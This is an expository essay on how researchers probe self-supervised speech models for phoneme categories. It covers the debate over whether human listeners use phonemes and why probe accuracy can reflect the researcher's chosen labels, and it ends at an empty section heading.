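# Projecting human phoneme categories onto speech models

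## Phonemes, speech models and probes

Phonemes are the consonants and vowels that distinguish the words of a language, and linguists write each word as a short string of them. Speech models are neural networks that take in recorded sound, which is a continuously changing pressure wave with no phonemes marked in it. Researchers who want to know what a speech model has learned often look for phonemes in its internal activity, usually by training a small classifier to predict phoneme labels from that activity. The classifier generally succeeds, but it is less clear what this shows, because the researcher chose the labels before looking at the model and the classifier can output nothing else. "Projecting phoneme categories" onto a model describes the risk that the categories come from the researcher rather than the model, and is not an established technical term.

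### Phones, phonemes and allophones

In the English word "pin", the opening of the lips is followed by a puff of air, called aspiration, which is missing in "spin". The two "p" sounds are different phones, meaning speech sounds as pronounced, and are written in square brackets as [pʰ] and [p]. No two English words differ only in that puff because, as UNLV's linguistics textbook *Students understanding the complexity of language* explains, the two sounds never occur in the same position. Linguists therefore count them as allophones, or variants, of one phoneme, written between slashes as /p/. Replacing the first sound of "pin" with /b/ gives a different word, "bin", so /p/ and /b/ are separate phonemes.

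Which sounds count as separate phonemes depends on the language. Psychology of Language's *2.1 Describing Sounds* points out that Hindi speakers treat aspirated and unaspirated t as two phonemes, while English speakers treat them as one.

English speakers often start "bin" with little or no vibration of the vocal folds before the lips open, so its first sound is close to the [p] of "spin". *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (Martin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) uses the parallel set "peak", "speak" and "beak", and transcribes "beak" as [pik]. The phone [p] is therefore ambiguous when heard alone, because it belongs to /p/ after an s and to /b/ at the start of a word. Sorting by sound groups "spin" with "bin" rather than with "pin", which has the same phoneme. These rare cases are valuable because the two ways of sorting agree over most of English,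 where a model that tracked only pronunciation could be mistaken for one that tracked phonemes.

### Coarticulation

Speakers start each sound before they finish the previous one. For example, the lips are already rounding for the vowel during the /d/ of /du/, but not during the /d/ of /di/. This overlap, called coarticulation, makes the acoustics of each sound depend on its neighbours.

The classic demonstration uses the syllables "di" and "du". Much of the information that identifies a /d/ is in the formant transitions, the quick glides in the resonances of the mouth as it moves from consonant to vowel. Teaching notes on speech perception from the University of Southern California show the glide rising before [i] and falling before [u]. The two glides sound like different chirps when played alone, but like the same [d] when played within their syllables. An editor also can't cut the consonant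 out of the recording, because wherever the cut falls, the first piece sounds either like a consonant plus a vowel or not like speech at all. The notes include synthetic "di", "da" and "du" trimmed to their first 25 milliseconds so that students can check this.

The speech scientist Alvin Liberman and his colleagues concluded in 1967 that the cues for successive phonemes are "intermixed in the sound stream". *Perception of the Speech Code Revisited* (Fowler, Shankweiler and Studdert-Kennedy, 2016) quotes this finding but contests what followed from it, since researchers still dispute whether phonemes exist in the signal, in the listener's mind, in both or in neither. The /d/ of /di/ and the /d/ of /du/ differ greatly in their acoustics, so a speech model that represents them separately is following the sound, while one that groups every /d/ together does so despite those differences.

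### How a self-supervised speech model works

A self-supervised speech model trains on recordings without transcripts. The three used most in this research, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, share a basic design in which a convolutional network feeds into a transformer.

*wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) set the dimensions that HuBERT later used. The model takes in audio as 16,000 numbers per second. Seven convolutional layers, each sliding short filters along the output of the layer below, shorten this sequence by a factor of 320, leaving one vector about every 20 milliseconds. Each of these time steps is called a frame. At this stage, a frame's vector reflects 25 milliseconds of sound.

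The transformer in wav2vec 2.0 has 12 layers in the smaller version and 24 in the larger. Each layer updates every frame's vector by mixing in information from the other frames of the recording. The resulting vector is that layer's representation of the frame, and in the smaller version it holds 768 numbers. From the first transformer layer onwards, a frame from the middle of a /d/ can therefore carry information from anywhere in the utterance. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) found that a single frame from the middle of a phone carries properties of the preceding and following phones.

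Training consists of hiding parts of the recording and making the model fill them in. For wav2vec 2.0, Baevski and colleagues hid about 49% of the frames, in stretches averaging 299 milliseconds, long enough to swallow several phones. At each hidden frame the transformer's output has to match the right target out of 101 candidates, namely the true one and 100 distractors from other hidden frames of the same recording. The targets are convolutional vectors that the model has first rounded to entries in a learned codebook. The loss for one frame is

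L = −log [ exp(s₀/κ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/κ) ]

where s₀ is the cosine similarity between the transformer's output and the true target, the sum runs over all 101 candidates, and κ is a constant that Baevski and colleagues set to 0.1. The loss is small when the true target is much more similar to the output than any distractor is. A second term in the training objective encourages even use of the codebook, which allows up to 102,400 different codes. That number has nothing to do with how many phonemes English has.

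*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) replaced the matching task with classification. The team first used k-means, an algorithm that sorts vectors into a fixed number of clusters by distance, to group standard measurements of the sound spectrum (mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs) into 100 clusters. Each frame's cluster number became its label. The model then received recordings with stretches hidden and was trained to predict the labels of the hidden frames only. Next, the team clustered this first model's sixth-layer representations into 500 groups and trained again on the new labels. Hsu and colleagues argue that the method relies on the labels being consistent, even if they are poor guides to speech sounds.

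HuBERT is trained without phoneme labels, but its training builds in discrete categories, so any discrete groups later found in its representations may be a result of that design. WavLM builds on HuBERT and adds a denoising task.

Engineers train a supervised recogniser, by contrast, on recordings paired with transcripts, so people supply the letters or words it must produce. Engineers often combine the two approaches. For example, Baevski and colleagues added a new output layer on top of wav2vec 2.0 and trained the combination on transcribed speech, a step called fine-tuning.

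### How researchers build a phoneme probe

A probe is a small classifier trained on the representations of a frozen model, whose weights no longer change. Training a probe to classify phonemes requires a label for every frame, and making those labels takes some work.

If the audio comes with a transcript, software can do most of the labelling. A pronouncing dictionary turns each word into phonemes, and a speech recogniser then finds the start and end times that best fit that sequence to the audio, a process called forced alignment. Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała (2017), in *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech*, used a toolkit called Gentle and dropped the few utterances on which it failed. If the aligner places the /b/ of "bin" at 0 to 60 milliseconds, the vowel at 60 to 180 and the /n/ at 180 to 300, and each frame lasts 20 milliseconds, then three frames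 are labelled /b/, six /ɪ/ and six /n/.

The alternative is a corpus that people segmented by hand. The standard one is TIMIT, which has about five hours of read American English. *Probing Acoustic Representations for Phonetic Properties* (Ma, Ryant and Liberman, 2020) took its frame labels from TIMIT.

The probe itself is usually linear. It multiplies the representation h by a set of weights for each phoneme k, giving a score wₖ·h + bₖ, and converts the scores to probabilities:

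p(k | h) = exp(wₖ·h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h + bⱼ)

Training adjusts only the weights w and the offsets b. With 39 sound classes and 768 numbers per frame, there are just under 30,000 weights. The researcher then measures accuracy on recordings not used in training. Alishahi and colleagues trained on two thirds of a sample of 5,000 utterances and tested on the rest. Before training, they averaged the frames of each phoneme into one vector, a common variant that gives one prediction per phoneme instead of one per frame.

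The labels reflect two decisions made before training starts. The first is to draw sharp boundaries between phonemes. The glide from /d/ into /i/ carries information about both sounds, yet every frame in it gets a single label, so a frame at 59 milliseconds may be labelled a consonant and the next one a vowel. The second is the choice of categories. A dictionary gives "pin" and "spin" the same /p/, so an aligner that works from it merges the two allophones, whether or not the model distinguishes them.

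Martin and colleagues experimentally varied the choice of categories by labelling the same recordings in two ways. Their phonemic labels group the "p" of "speak" with the "p" of "peak" rather than the "b" of "beak", while their phonetic labels group it with the "b" of "beak" rather than the "p" of "peak". The model is also the same in both conditions, and a separate probe can learn each labelling scheme.

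### ABX error

The other common measure requires no training and tests whether sounds of one category lie closer to each other than to sounds of another. Suppose X and A are two recordings of a speaker saying "bag", and B is a recording of the same speaker saying "beg". The researcher passes all three through the model and compares the distances from X's representation to those of A and B, after aligning the recordings in time because they differ in length. The result counts as correct if X is closer to A and as an error if X is closer to B.

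Poli, Chemla and Dupoux (2025), in *fastabx*, a software library for these tests, give the formal version. For a set C of triples (a, b, x), in which a and x share a category and b does not, the score is

D = (1/|C|) Σ ( 1[d(a,x) < d(b,x)] + ½ · 1[d(a,x) = d(b,x)] )

where d is the distance and each bracket counts 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not, so that ties earn half a point. ABX error is 1 − D, averaged over speakers, contexts and pairs of phonemes. In *Learning weakly supervised multimodal phoneme embeddings* (2017) the scale runs from zero, for perfectly separated categories, to 50%, for chance.

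In the standard phoneme test, A, B and X all have the same neighbouring sounds, as "bag" and "beg" do. This avoids the /di/ and /du/ problem, because a /d/ before /i/ is only compared with other sounds before /i/. A stricter version puts X in a different context from A and B. *Visually grounded models of spoken language* (2021) gives the example A = "tu", B = "du", X = "ti", where the right answer is "tu" because it has the same consonant as X. A low error on this version does require representations of a consonant to be somewhat similar before different vowels. Two papers can therefore both report "ABX error on phonemes" but have run tests of quite different difficulty.

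While writing their library, Poli and colleagues discovered that a widely used older implementation dropped the last frame of every representation. Scores from the two do not exactly match unless the user turns the old behaviour back on in the new library.

### Why phonemes, and what a result can mean

Phonemes appeal to people who interpret neural networks because the hard work of defining and labelling the categories seems to be done already. The inventory is small, and the list of General American phonemes that Alishahi and colleagues used has 24 consonants and fewer vowels. Textbooks print such lists, dictionaries use them to show pronunciation, and TIMIT provides hand-labelled examples, so a researcher can score a model against existing labels from the start of a project.

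There is no single settled set of phoneme labels to score against. TIMIT's annotators used 61 labels, which researchers usually merge into 39 before reporting a score, as Ma and colleagues did. A Hindi phoneme inventory would divide the stops differently.

Ma and colleagues also state the usual inference with unusual clarity. If a simple classifier can identify phones from a model's output alone, they write, this is "evidence that the encoder has learned relevant phonetic properties". As a modest claim about information that is hard to fault. But "has learned phonemes" can mean at least three things, and readers slide easily from one to another:

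- Phoneme labels are decodable, that is, a probe can recover them from the representations.
- The representations are organised by phoneme, so that instances of one phoneme group together and apart from the others.
- The model's output depends on that organisation.

A linear probe can decode phonemes perfectly even when distances between sounds hardly reflect them. For example, a model might represent each sound with two numbers. The first ranges from 0 to 100 and varies with the speaker, the loudness and the following vowel. The second is 0 for every /d/ and 1 for every /g/, so a linear probe can use it to classify every sound correctly. But distances depend almost entirely on the first number. The nearest neighbours of a given /d/ are therefore sounds from a similar voice in a similar context, about as many of them /g/ as /d/, and ABX error is near 50%.

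Real representations have hundreds of dimensions and fall somewhere between this and tidy clusters. They may also have tidy clusters that are not phonemes. Suppose /d/ before /i/ forms one tight group and /d/ before /u/ forms another, far away. A probe can still assign both to /d/, and the standard ABX test will still give a low error because it compares sounds in matched contexts. But the grouping would be finer than the phoneme. Calling it phonemic would credit the model with merging the two groups, when the researcher merged them by giving both the same label.

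Neither probe accuracy nor ABX error shows whether the model's output depends on the difference between /d/ and /g/. In the toy model, the next layer might multiply the small number by zero, in which case a probe could detect the difference but it would not affect the output. Or the next layer might rely heavily on the small number, even though it contributes almost nothing to the distances, and the model would then use the distinction without grouping sounds by it. Researchers can tell these cases apart with an intervention, in which they change the representation and observe the effect on the output. For example, they could switch the small number from 0 to 1 partway through the network and check whether HuBERT predicts a different cluster for a hidden frame, or whether a fine-tuned recogniser changes its transcription from "down" to "gown".

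## Whether human listeners use phonemes

A researcher who scores a speech model against phoneme labels treats phonemes as the right answer, but psychologists have disagreed for half a century about whether even human listeners use them. Kazanina, Bowers and Idsardi (2017), in *Phonemes*, argue that listeners do, while conceding that theirs "is the minority view today".

Researchers disagree about what happens between hearing a sound and recognizing a word. On the traditional account, a listener turns the sound of "cat" into the string /k/, /æ/, /t/ and uses that string to look the word up in memory. These units have to be the size of a single consonant or vowel, and abstract enough that allophones such as the "c" of "cat" and the "ck" of "duck" count as the same unit. Critics have disputed both the size and the abstractness of the units.

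### The case against phonemes

If listeners work upwards from the sound, they need units that sound much the same each time, but the /d/ in "di" sounds different from the /d/ in "du". The psychologist Dominic Massaro therefore proposed that people recognise whole syllables or half-syllables, which vary much less. Phonemes also lack clean boundaries. Casserly and Pisoni (2010) note in *Speech perception and production* that even the jump in loudness after the [p] in "typical" carries information about both the consonant and the vowel.

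Reaction times seemed to be evidence for syllables too. In an experiment that Kazanina and colleagues review, Savin and Bever played nonsense syllables such as "thowj", "tuwp" and "barg" and asked people to respond as soon as they heard a target. People responded faster when the target was a whole syllable ("barg") than when it was a phoneme (/b/), which is odd if they build syllables out of phonemes.

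Other researchers prefer smaller units called phonological features, such as voicing or nasality. Hickok's model of speech processing goes directly from features to syllables and uses phonemes only for speaking. Mesgarani and colleagues recorded from human auditory cortex and found sites that respond to single features. They tentatively suggested that features handle overlapping sounds better than phonemes do.

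In *How are words stored in memory?*, Port (2007) argues that people store words as detailed auditory memories that include the speaker's voice. His main evidence is a 1993 experiment by Palmeri, Goldinger and Pisoni. Listeners heard a long list of recorded words and said whether each one had already appeared. They were right over 90% of the time when fewer than four words had come in between, and about 70% of the time after 64. They did 8% better when a word was repeated in the same recording rather than in a different voice, although the experimenters had told them to ignore the voices. This advantage was no smaller with 20 voices than with two. Deliberately remembering who said each word should get harder with more voices, so Port concludes that people store voices automatically.

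A string of phonemes doesn't record the speaker's voice. Port thinks that listeners can still produce abstractions when they need them, much as someone asked the usual colour of a tomato can consult many remembered tomatoes. He thinks speech feels like a row of consonants and vowels because people have learned to read. Consistent with this, adults who cannot read struggle to remove the first consonant from a spoken word, and even literate speakers of Mandarin, whose script is not alphabetic, often lack awareness of individual consonants and vowels.

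Reinisch and colleagues tested more directly whether phoneme categories are abstract. They trained listeners to hear an ambiguous sound, halfway between [b] and [d], as one or the other before the vowel /a/. If the training had changed a general /b/ or /d/ category, it should also have changed what they heard before /u/, but it did not.

### The reply from phonemes' defenders

Kazanina and colleagues accept most of these findings but dispute what follows from them. They argue that the variation between "di" and "du" rules out phonemes only if listeners have to discover them from sound alone, and that knowledge of words can help. Norris, McQueen and Cutler played Dutch listeners a sound between [f] and [s]. One group heard it at the end of words that should end in f, such as "witlof" (chicory), and another at the end of words that should end in s. Afterwards, the first group was more likely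 to hear ambiguous syllables as ending in [f], so the words had shifted the boundary between the two sounds. Kazanina and colleagues acknowledge that words could shape syllables in the same way, so this removes an objection to phonemes without showing that they exist.

They also argue that listeners' use of syllables does not rule out their use of phonemes. People may respond faster to syllables because they become conscious of them sooner. Memory for voices may belong to a separate system. Hearing a word once makes it easier to identify later, and in older people and people with amnesia, whose memory for events is poor, this benefit does not depend on hearing the same voice again. The failure of training to carry over to /u/ is also compatible with phonemes, because phonological theory has always included context-specific variants alongside them. Learning one variant need not change how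 a listener hears another, just as getting used to an ornate capital "A" need not change how a reader sees a small "a".

Kazanina and colleagues raise a problem with this defence themselves. If phonemes can coexist with whatever else an experiment finds, it is hard to see what would refute them. They answer that no theory ever made phonemes the only unit, so evidence for syllables counts against phonemes only if one also assumes that a theory should have no more units than it needs. Port makes that assumption. He grants that people probably store some abstractions, especially if they can read, but considers them redundant if detailed memories can serve the same purpose. The argument therefore depends on whether anything in speech perception requires phonemes.

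Some experiments show that listeners process individual consonants. Bonatti and colleagues played people an unbroken stream of nonsense words from families that shared the same consonants, such as "puragi", "puregy", "poragy" and "poregi". The order of the syllables gave no clue to where words began, yet people later preferred "puragi" to "ragiby", a sequence that straddled two words. They must have tracked which consonants followed each other, despite the vowels in between. In other experiments, people who heard "banket" in one ear and "lanket" in the other sometimes reported hearing "blanket". Morais and colleagues found such single-sound fusions at rates of 52% in literate Portuguese speakers and 37% in illiterate ones. Literacy seems to strengthen the effect but can't be its only source.

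The fusions are better evidence for the size of the units than for their abstractness, because a listener could hear "blanket" while storing a separate unit for every variant of /l/. Kazanina and colleagues' evidence for abstractness comes partly from a 2016 experiment by Bowers, Kazanina and Andermane. After hearing a sound repeatedly, people are less likely to report it in an ambiguous stimulus. Listeners became more likely to hear a blend of "bump" and "dump" as "dump" after hearing either words that begin with b, such as "bail", or words that end with it, such as "club". This suggests that listeners use the same /b/ unit in both positions. But Samuel ran further experiments and concluded in *Psycholinguists should resist the allure of linguistic units as perceptual units* (2020) that the result was an artefact. He argues that listeners use almost any sound pattern they have heard often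 enough, and that psychologists should stop looking for a privileged unit.

Kazanina and colleagues rely most on evidence from linguistics, which they say psychologists have neglected by testing single words. When a speaker adds "-ing" to "stamp", the /p/ moves into the second syllable, giving "stam-ping". A listener who had only syllables would have to learn by rote that "stam" here is related to "stamp". French speakers also move consonants across word boundaries, so "nouvelle amie" (new friend) becomes "nou-ve-lla-mie", and listeners still recognise "amie". In a Tagalog word game called Golagat, players reverse all the phonemes of a word, just as "Golagat" is "Tagalog" reversed. To follow the game, they have to recognise the final /g/ of "Tagalog" as the first /g/ of "Golagat".

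Word games are played consciously, so they might show only what people can work out when they try. The "stamping" example is harder to dismiss, because even children understand new forms of words they have just learned. Still, someone could recognise a word first and work out its phonemes afterwards. Kazanina and colleagues counter this with evidence that listeners detected a target phoneme inside syllables their language does not allow, which they could not have done by recalling a stored word or syllable. Port would say that the patterns linguists describe belong to the speech of a community, and that individuals need not store words in that form.

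Milin, Tucker and Divjak (2020) take a middle position in *A learning perspective on the emergence of abstractions*. They think the findings on detailed memory suggest that phoneme-like units are "not necessarily the whole story", and they allow that the units people use may differ between languages or even individuals.

### Categorical perception

Categorical perception was central to early theories of how listeners turn continuous sound into discrete units. Researchers usually demonstrate it by varying voice onset time, the delay between the release of a consonant and the start of vocal fold vibration. According to *Moving away from deficiency models* (2022), this delay is around 0 milliseconds for /b/ and around 60 for /p/, with a boundary near 20. Listeners are poor at telling 40 milliseconds from 60, which are both /p/, but good at telling 10 from 30, although both pairs differ by 20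 milliseconds.

Researchers establish the effect by comparing two tasks. In identification, listeners label each sound as /b/ or /p/. In discrimination, they often take the human version of the ABX test, saying whether a third sound, X, repeats A or B. Suppose that listeners kept nothing but a label for each sound, and labelled A as /b/ with probability p₁ and B as /b/ with probability p₂. They would have to guess whenever A and B got the same label, and if they labelled each sound independently, their expected accuracy would be

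P(correct) = ½ + ½ (p₁ − p₂)²

If everyone calls two sounds /p/, the predicted discrimination score is 50%, which is chance. If listeners call one sound /b/ 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, it is 82%. Perception counts as categorical when listeners' actual discrimination matches the scores predicted from their labels. *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks* (2021) notes that this happens more reliably for consonants than for vowels, and that listeners can also hear differences within a category.

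The results depend heavily on the task. In ABX, listeners have to hold several sounds in memory, where a label may last longer than the sound itself. *Grouping in object recognition* (2009), which is mainly about vision, describes an easier version in which listeners hear one sound at a time and decide whether it is A or B, with the same pair throughout a block. In this version, they detect much smaller differences in voice onset time, and their sensitivity no longer follows the category boundaries of their language.

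*The myth of categorical perception* (McMurray, 2022) therefore treats the effect as a product of the tasks. In a 2021 talk, *Categorical perception*, McMurray said that 50 years of work with discrimination, priming, eye tracking and brain responses had "roundly rejected" the older account. In the 2022 paper, he says only that this work rejected the strongest forms of that account.

One of the eye-tracking studies, by McMurray, Tanenhaus and Aslin, showed people pictures that included a bear and a pear while they heard "bear". The voice onset time varied but always stayed within the range for /b/. The closer it came to the boundary with /p/, the more they looked at the pear, which suggests that differences within /b/ affected which words they considered. Kazanina and colleagues reply that an untypical /b/ might partly activate /p/ as well. In their theory the categories in memory are discrete,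 but a sound can activate them to different degrees. The study is therefore good evidence that listeners keep more than a phoneme label, but much weaker evidence that they don't use phonemes.

Labelling tasks are ambiguous too. Apfelbaum, Kutlu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Don't force it! Gradient speech categorization calls for continuous categorization tasks* that continuous perception can produce results that look categorical, and the reverse. For example, a listener might hear a sound as 60% /b/-like and still press the "b" button every time, because the task offers only two buttons. Someone who hears only discrete categories but makes random errors near the boundary could produce a gradual response curve. Apfelbaum and colleagues recommend letting people mark a point on a line instead.

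Weak categorical effects do not show that listeners lack categories either. Kronrod, Coppess and Feldman (2016), in *A unified account of categorical effects in phonetic perception*, model listeners who combine the sound they hear with their knowledge of categories to infer what the speaker meant to say. In the simplest case, with one known category and normally distributed variation, the listener's best estimate is

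T = (σ_c² · S + σ_n² · μ) / (σ_c² + σ_n²)

where S is the sound as heard, μ is the category's average, σ_c² is the variation in what speakers intend within the category, and σ_n² is the noise. If the category is narrow compared with the noise, the estimate moves towards μ, and different sounds within the category come to seem alike. If the category is wide, the estimate stays close to S. The same model can therefore produce strong effects for consonants and almost continuous perception for vowels, even though its listeners have categories in both cases.

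### What infants learn

During their first year, infants generally become worse at telling apart sounds that their language does not distinguish, by 6–8 months for vowels and 10–12 months for consonants. They also become better at telling apart sounds that their language does distinguish. The standard explanation is that they have learned the consonant and vowel categories of their language.

In *Do Infants Really Learn Phonetic Categories?*, Feldman, Goldwater and colleagues (2021) object that telling two sounds apart does not require sorting them into categories. In a typical experiment, a baby hears examples of one sound until it loses interest, and then hears a different sound. If the baby looks longer, it has noticed a change. But it could notice the change just because the new sound is unlike the previous ones, without assigning any of them to a category.

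Feldman and colleagues separate three effects that researchers usually treat as signs of category knowledge:

- **A sharp boundary in labelling.** Listeners switch abruptly from one label to the other. The task involves labels, so it does require categories.
- **A peak in discrimination near the boundary.** This suggests that sounds form tight clusters in the listener's perception, but the listener need not treat the clusters as discrete units.
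- **Greater sensitivity to some acoustic dimensions than to others.** English listeners comparing [r] and [l] are more sensitive to the third resonance of the vocal tract than to the second, while Japanese listeners are about equally sensitive to both. Feldman and colleagues argue that this needs neither categories nor clusters.

Sensitivity to speech sounds, labelling and peaks in discrimination don't develop together, as they should if category learning drove all three. Sensitivity changes substantially in the first year, but the few studies of labelling in infants found extremely shallow boundaries. These get steeper between the ages of three and seven, and the discrimination peaks sharpen over the same period. One-month-olds have a peak for voice onset time, but so do nonhuman animals, and a meta-analysis found no evidence that it sharpens during the first year. That peak probably comes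 from the way ears work rather than from learning English.

Feldman and colleagues suggest that infants first learn a perceptual space, a set of distances between sounds, and only later divide it into categories. In a simple case, the sounds a baby hears might vary widely along one dimension and very little along another. If the baby stopped attending to the second dimension, it would lose the ability to hear differences along it without having grouped any sounds. Schatz and colleagues' simulation is one of the few worked-out accounts of this kind. Learning categories later would also be easier, because by then a child knows many words and can tell which differences in sound change their meaning.

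Experiments in which infants learn to turn their heads when a sound changes are a problem for this account. Infants trained on one speaker's consonants or vowels can respond correctly to new speakers, as though they already knew that a change of phoneme matters and a change of voice does not. But a toy lights up as a reward for each correct turn, so they may learn this rule during the experiment. Kuhl, who ran some of these studies, noticed that infants at first also turned when only the speaker or the pitch changed, and did so less as the session went on. Feldman and colleagues do not rule out early categories, and say there is still little evidence to decide between the two accounts.

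Kazanina and colleagues cite recordings of adults' early brain responses to [da] and [ta] as strong evidence that phonemes are units of perception. The responses depend on whether the two consonants are separate phonemes in the listener's language, as in Russian, or variants of one phoneme, as in Korean. But a perceptual space shaped by years of hearing Russian or Korean could also produce this difference.

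### More than one analysis of the same language

Even if listeners use phonemes, researchers still have to decide which ones. In *The Non-uniqueness of Phonemic Solutions of Phonetic Systems* (1934), the linguist Yuen Ren Chao argued that a language's sounds can have several phonemic analyses, each suited to different purposes. For example, the "ch" of "chin" can count as a single phoneme or as /t/ followed by the "sh" sound.

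The "p" of "spin" is another example. English has no word "sbin" to contrast with "spin", so the test that separates /p/ from /b/ in "pin" and "bin" can't be applied after an s. Dictionaries write /p/, but a linguist who gave more weight to pronunciation could write /b/. A model that grouped the "p" of "speak" with the "b" of "beak" would not match Martin and colleagues' phonemic labels, but it would match the /b/ analysis.

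*Within-Speaker Perception and Production of Two Marginal Contrasts in Illinois English* (2022) discusses contrasts that are intermediate between separate phonemes and variants of one phoneme. A probe's labels have to count each such pair of sounds as either two phonemes or one.

### Comparing a model with people

If a probe accurately decodes phonemes from a speech model, the result would fit both theories of human listening. Kazanina and colleagues could see it as a sign that the model resembles a human listener. But Port thinks people store detailed memories and compute abstractions from them when needed, so those memories would also contain enough information to recover phonemes.

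A model that keeps the /d/ of "di" far from the /d/ of "du" may still resemble human listeners, since Reinisch and colleagues' listeners also failed to carry what they had learned from one vowel to another. Nor would finding such context-specific variants show that phonemes are missing, because the two can exist together, as Kazanina and colleagues argue.

A claim that a model is human-like therefore needs a particular human result to compare the model with, preferably from the same sounds and a similar task. For instance, an experiment could test whether a model's preference for "pear" over "bear" rises gradually with voice onset time, as people's glances did. A match would show that the model shares that sensitivity with people, whichever side is right about phonemes. Comparing the model with the evidence that Kazanina and colleagues consider their best would take a different experiment,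 on whether the model connects "stamp" with "stamping". A phoneme probe's accuracy on single frames is very little evidence of that connection.

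## Why a probe can find categories a model does not use

A phoneme probe can be highly accurate on a speech model that has no phoneme categories. Two short calculations show how this can happen. Experiments on text models, where researchers began to examine probes critically in the late 2010s, show that it matters in practice.

In matrix form, the linear probe is

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W has a row of weights for each class, b holds the offsets, and softmax is the conversion from scores to probabilities. The researcher sets the number of rows by choosing how many classes there are, and the labels fix what each row stands for. The boundary between classes j and k lies where their scores tie:

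(wⱼ − wₖ)·h + bⱼ − bₖ = 0

Training places a probe's boundary between phonemes wherever it best separates the labels. If the researcher relabels the same recordings and retrains the probe, the boundary moves, although the model has not changed. The probe also has no output for "none of these", so even when given a recording of a cough, it divides all of its probability among the phonemes.

### Two worked examples

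Suppose a model stores voice onset time as a single number v. In the test recordings, v is spread evenly from 0 to 100 milliseconds. The later layers use v only as a continuous quantity, for instance by multiplying it by a constant and adding the result to a prediction about the next frame.

One researcher labels every sound below 30 milliseconds /b/ and every other sound /p/. A probe with a single weight can learn this:

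p(/p/ | v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(v − 30)))

If a is large, the probe classifies almost every sound correctly. If a second researcher prefers a cut at 50 milliseconds, changing the 30 in the formula to 50 gives an equally accurate probe. A third researcher who wants three classes, divided at 33 and 67 milliseconds, can use the scores 0, a(v − 33) and a(2v − 100), because the first is highest below 33, the second between 33 and 67, and the third above 67. All three researchers can report accuracy near 100% even though the model has none of their boundaries, so we can't tell from accuracy which categories the model uses, or whether it uses any.

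English speakers produce many sounds with voice onset times near 0 milliseconds, many near 60 and fewer in between, so a boundary in the gap causes fewer errors than one through the middle of /p/. This gap comes from the way people speak, and any accurate representation of voice onset time would contain it. A probe that places its boundary there therefore does not show that the model has learned the English boundary.

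For the second example, suppose that a probe identifies 39 phonemes with 87% accuracy. Divide the phonemes into any two groups, and replace each phoneme in the probe's output with the name of its group. Every correct phoneme gives a correct group, and some of the wrong ones do too:

group accuracy = 87% + (percentage of sounds given a wrong phoneme from the right group) ≥ 87%

Each of the 39 phonemes can go into either of two groups, which makes 2³⁹ assignments. Half are duplicates, because swapping the names of the groups changes nothing, and one of the rest leaves a group empty. That leaves 2³⁸ − 1 groupings, or about 275 billion. A few would make sense to a phonetician, such as vowels against consonants, but most are arbitrary, such as the phonemes in "pumpkin" against all the others. A probe on a speech model's representations can still separate the phonemes in "pumpkin" from the others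 with at least 87% accuracy.

The merged probe is not necessarily a single linear probe, because it still computes 39 scores and picks the highest before looking up the group. In the voice onset time example, separating the middle class from the other two takes two boundaries, and a probe with one threshold gets only about two thirds of the sounds right. In 768 dimensions, if each phoneme formed a tight cluster, a flat boundary could almost always divide the 39 clusters in whatever way the researcher wanted, and separate linear probes could then learn all 275 billion groupings.

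Something similar happens in real models. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) used probes to study three language models doing arithmetic, and the probes decoded 1,445 of 1,620 candidate cases (89%). For most pairs of concepts, the probes relied on parts of the representation that overlapped more than expected by chance. One reason is that related concepts are functions of the same digits, much as the pumpkin grouping is a function of the phonemes. The paper concludes that accuracy alone is not evidence of structure specific to one concept.

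### Control tasks

The probe may also be doing the work itself. A representation can't contain more information about a phoneme than the recording it was computed from, or in symbols,

I(phoneme; h) ≤ I(phoneme; recording)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. A powerful enough probe with enough training data could therefore classify phonemes from the raw audio, in which case it would be a speech recogniser.

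Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe contributes by also giving it a task that had nothing to do with language. They used ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector depending on the rest of the sentence. The real task was to label words with 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it every time the word appeared, so "cat" might always be a verb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

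| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe scored 0.1 points higher on real tags, but it could also learn arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 greatly reduced this problem. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, did not reliably help.

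Selectivity also changed how the layers compared. A linear probe's accuracy was 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that processed ELMo's word vectors with random weights, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and only 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

One weakness of the control task is that accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. The labels are random, but they depend on the identity of the word, which some representations preserve better than others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that draws answers out of a language model by prompting it. The method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, which made it look like the least selective option, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper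 questions the assumption that random labels rule out any help from the representation.

Researchers still use control tasks, and recent work designs them around the shortcut a particular probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's written-out reasoning would produce a correct answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes at the layers reported in the main text outperformed this control.

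Control tasks do not solve the problem in the voice onset time example. Suppose the researcher gives each of 100 values of v a random label. A single threshold can't fit these labels and will get little more than half of them right, so selectivity will be about 40 points. But selectivity will be just as high for the cut at 50 milliseconds as for the cut at 30. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That is true here only in a weak sense, because v encodes which side of 50 or 71 milliseconds a sound is on just as well as it encodes which side of 30.

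### Description length

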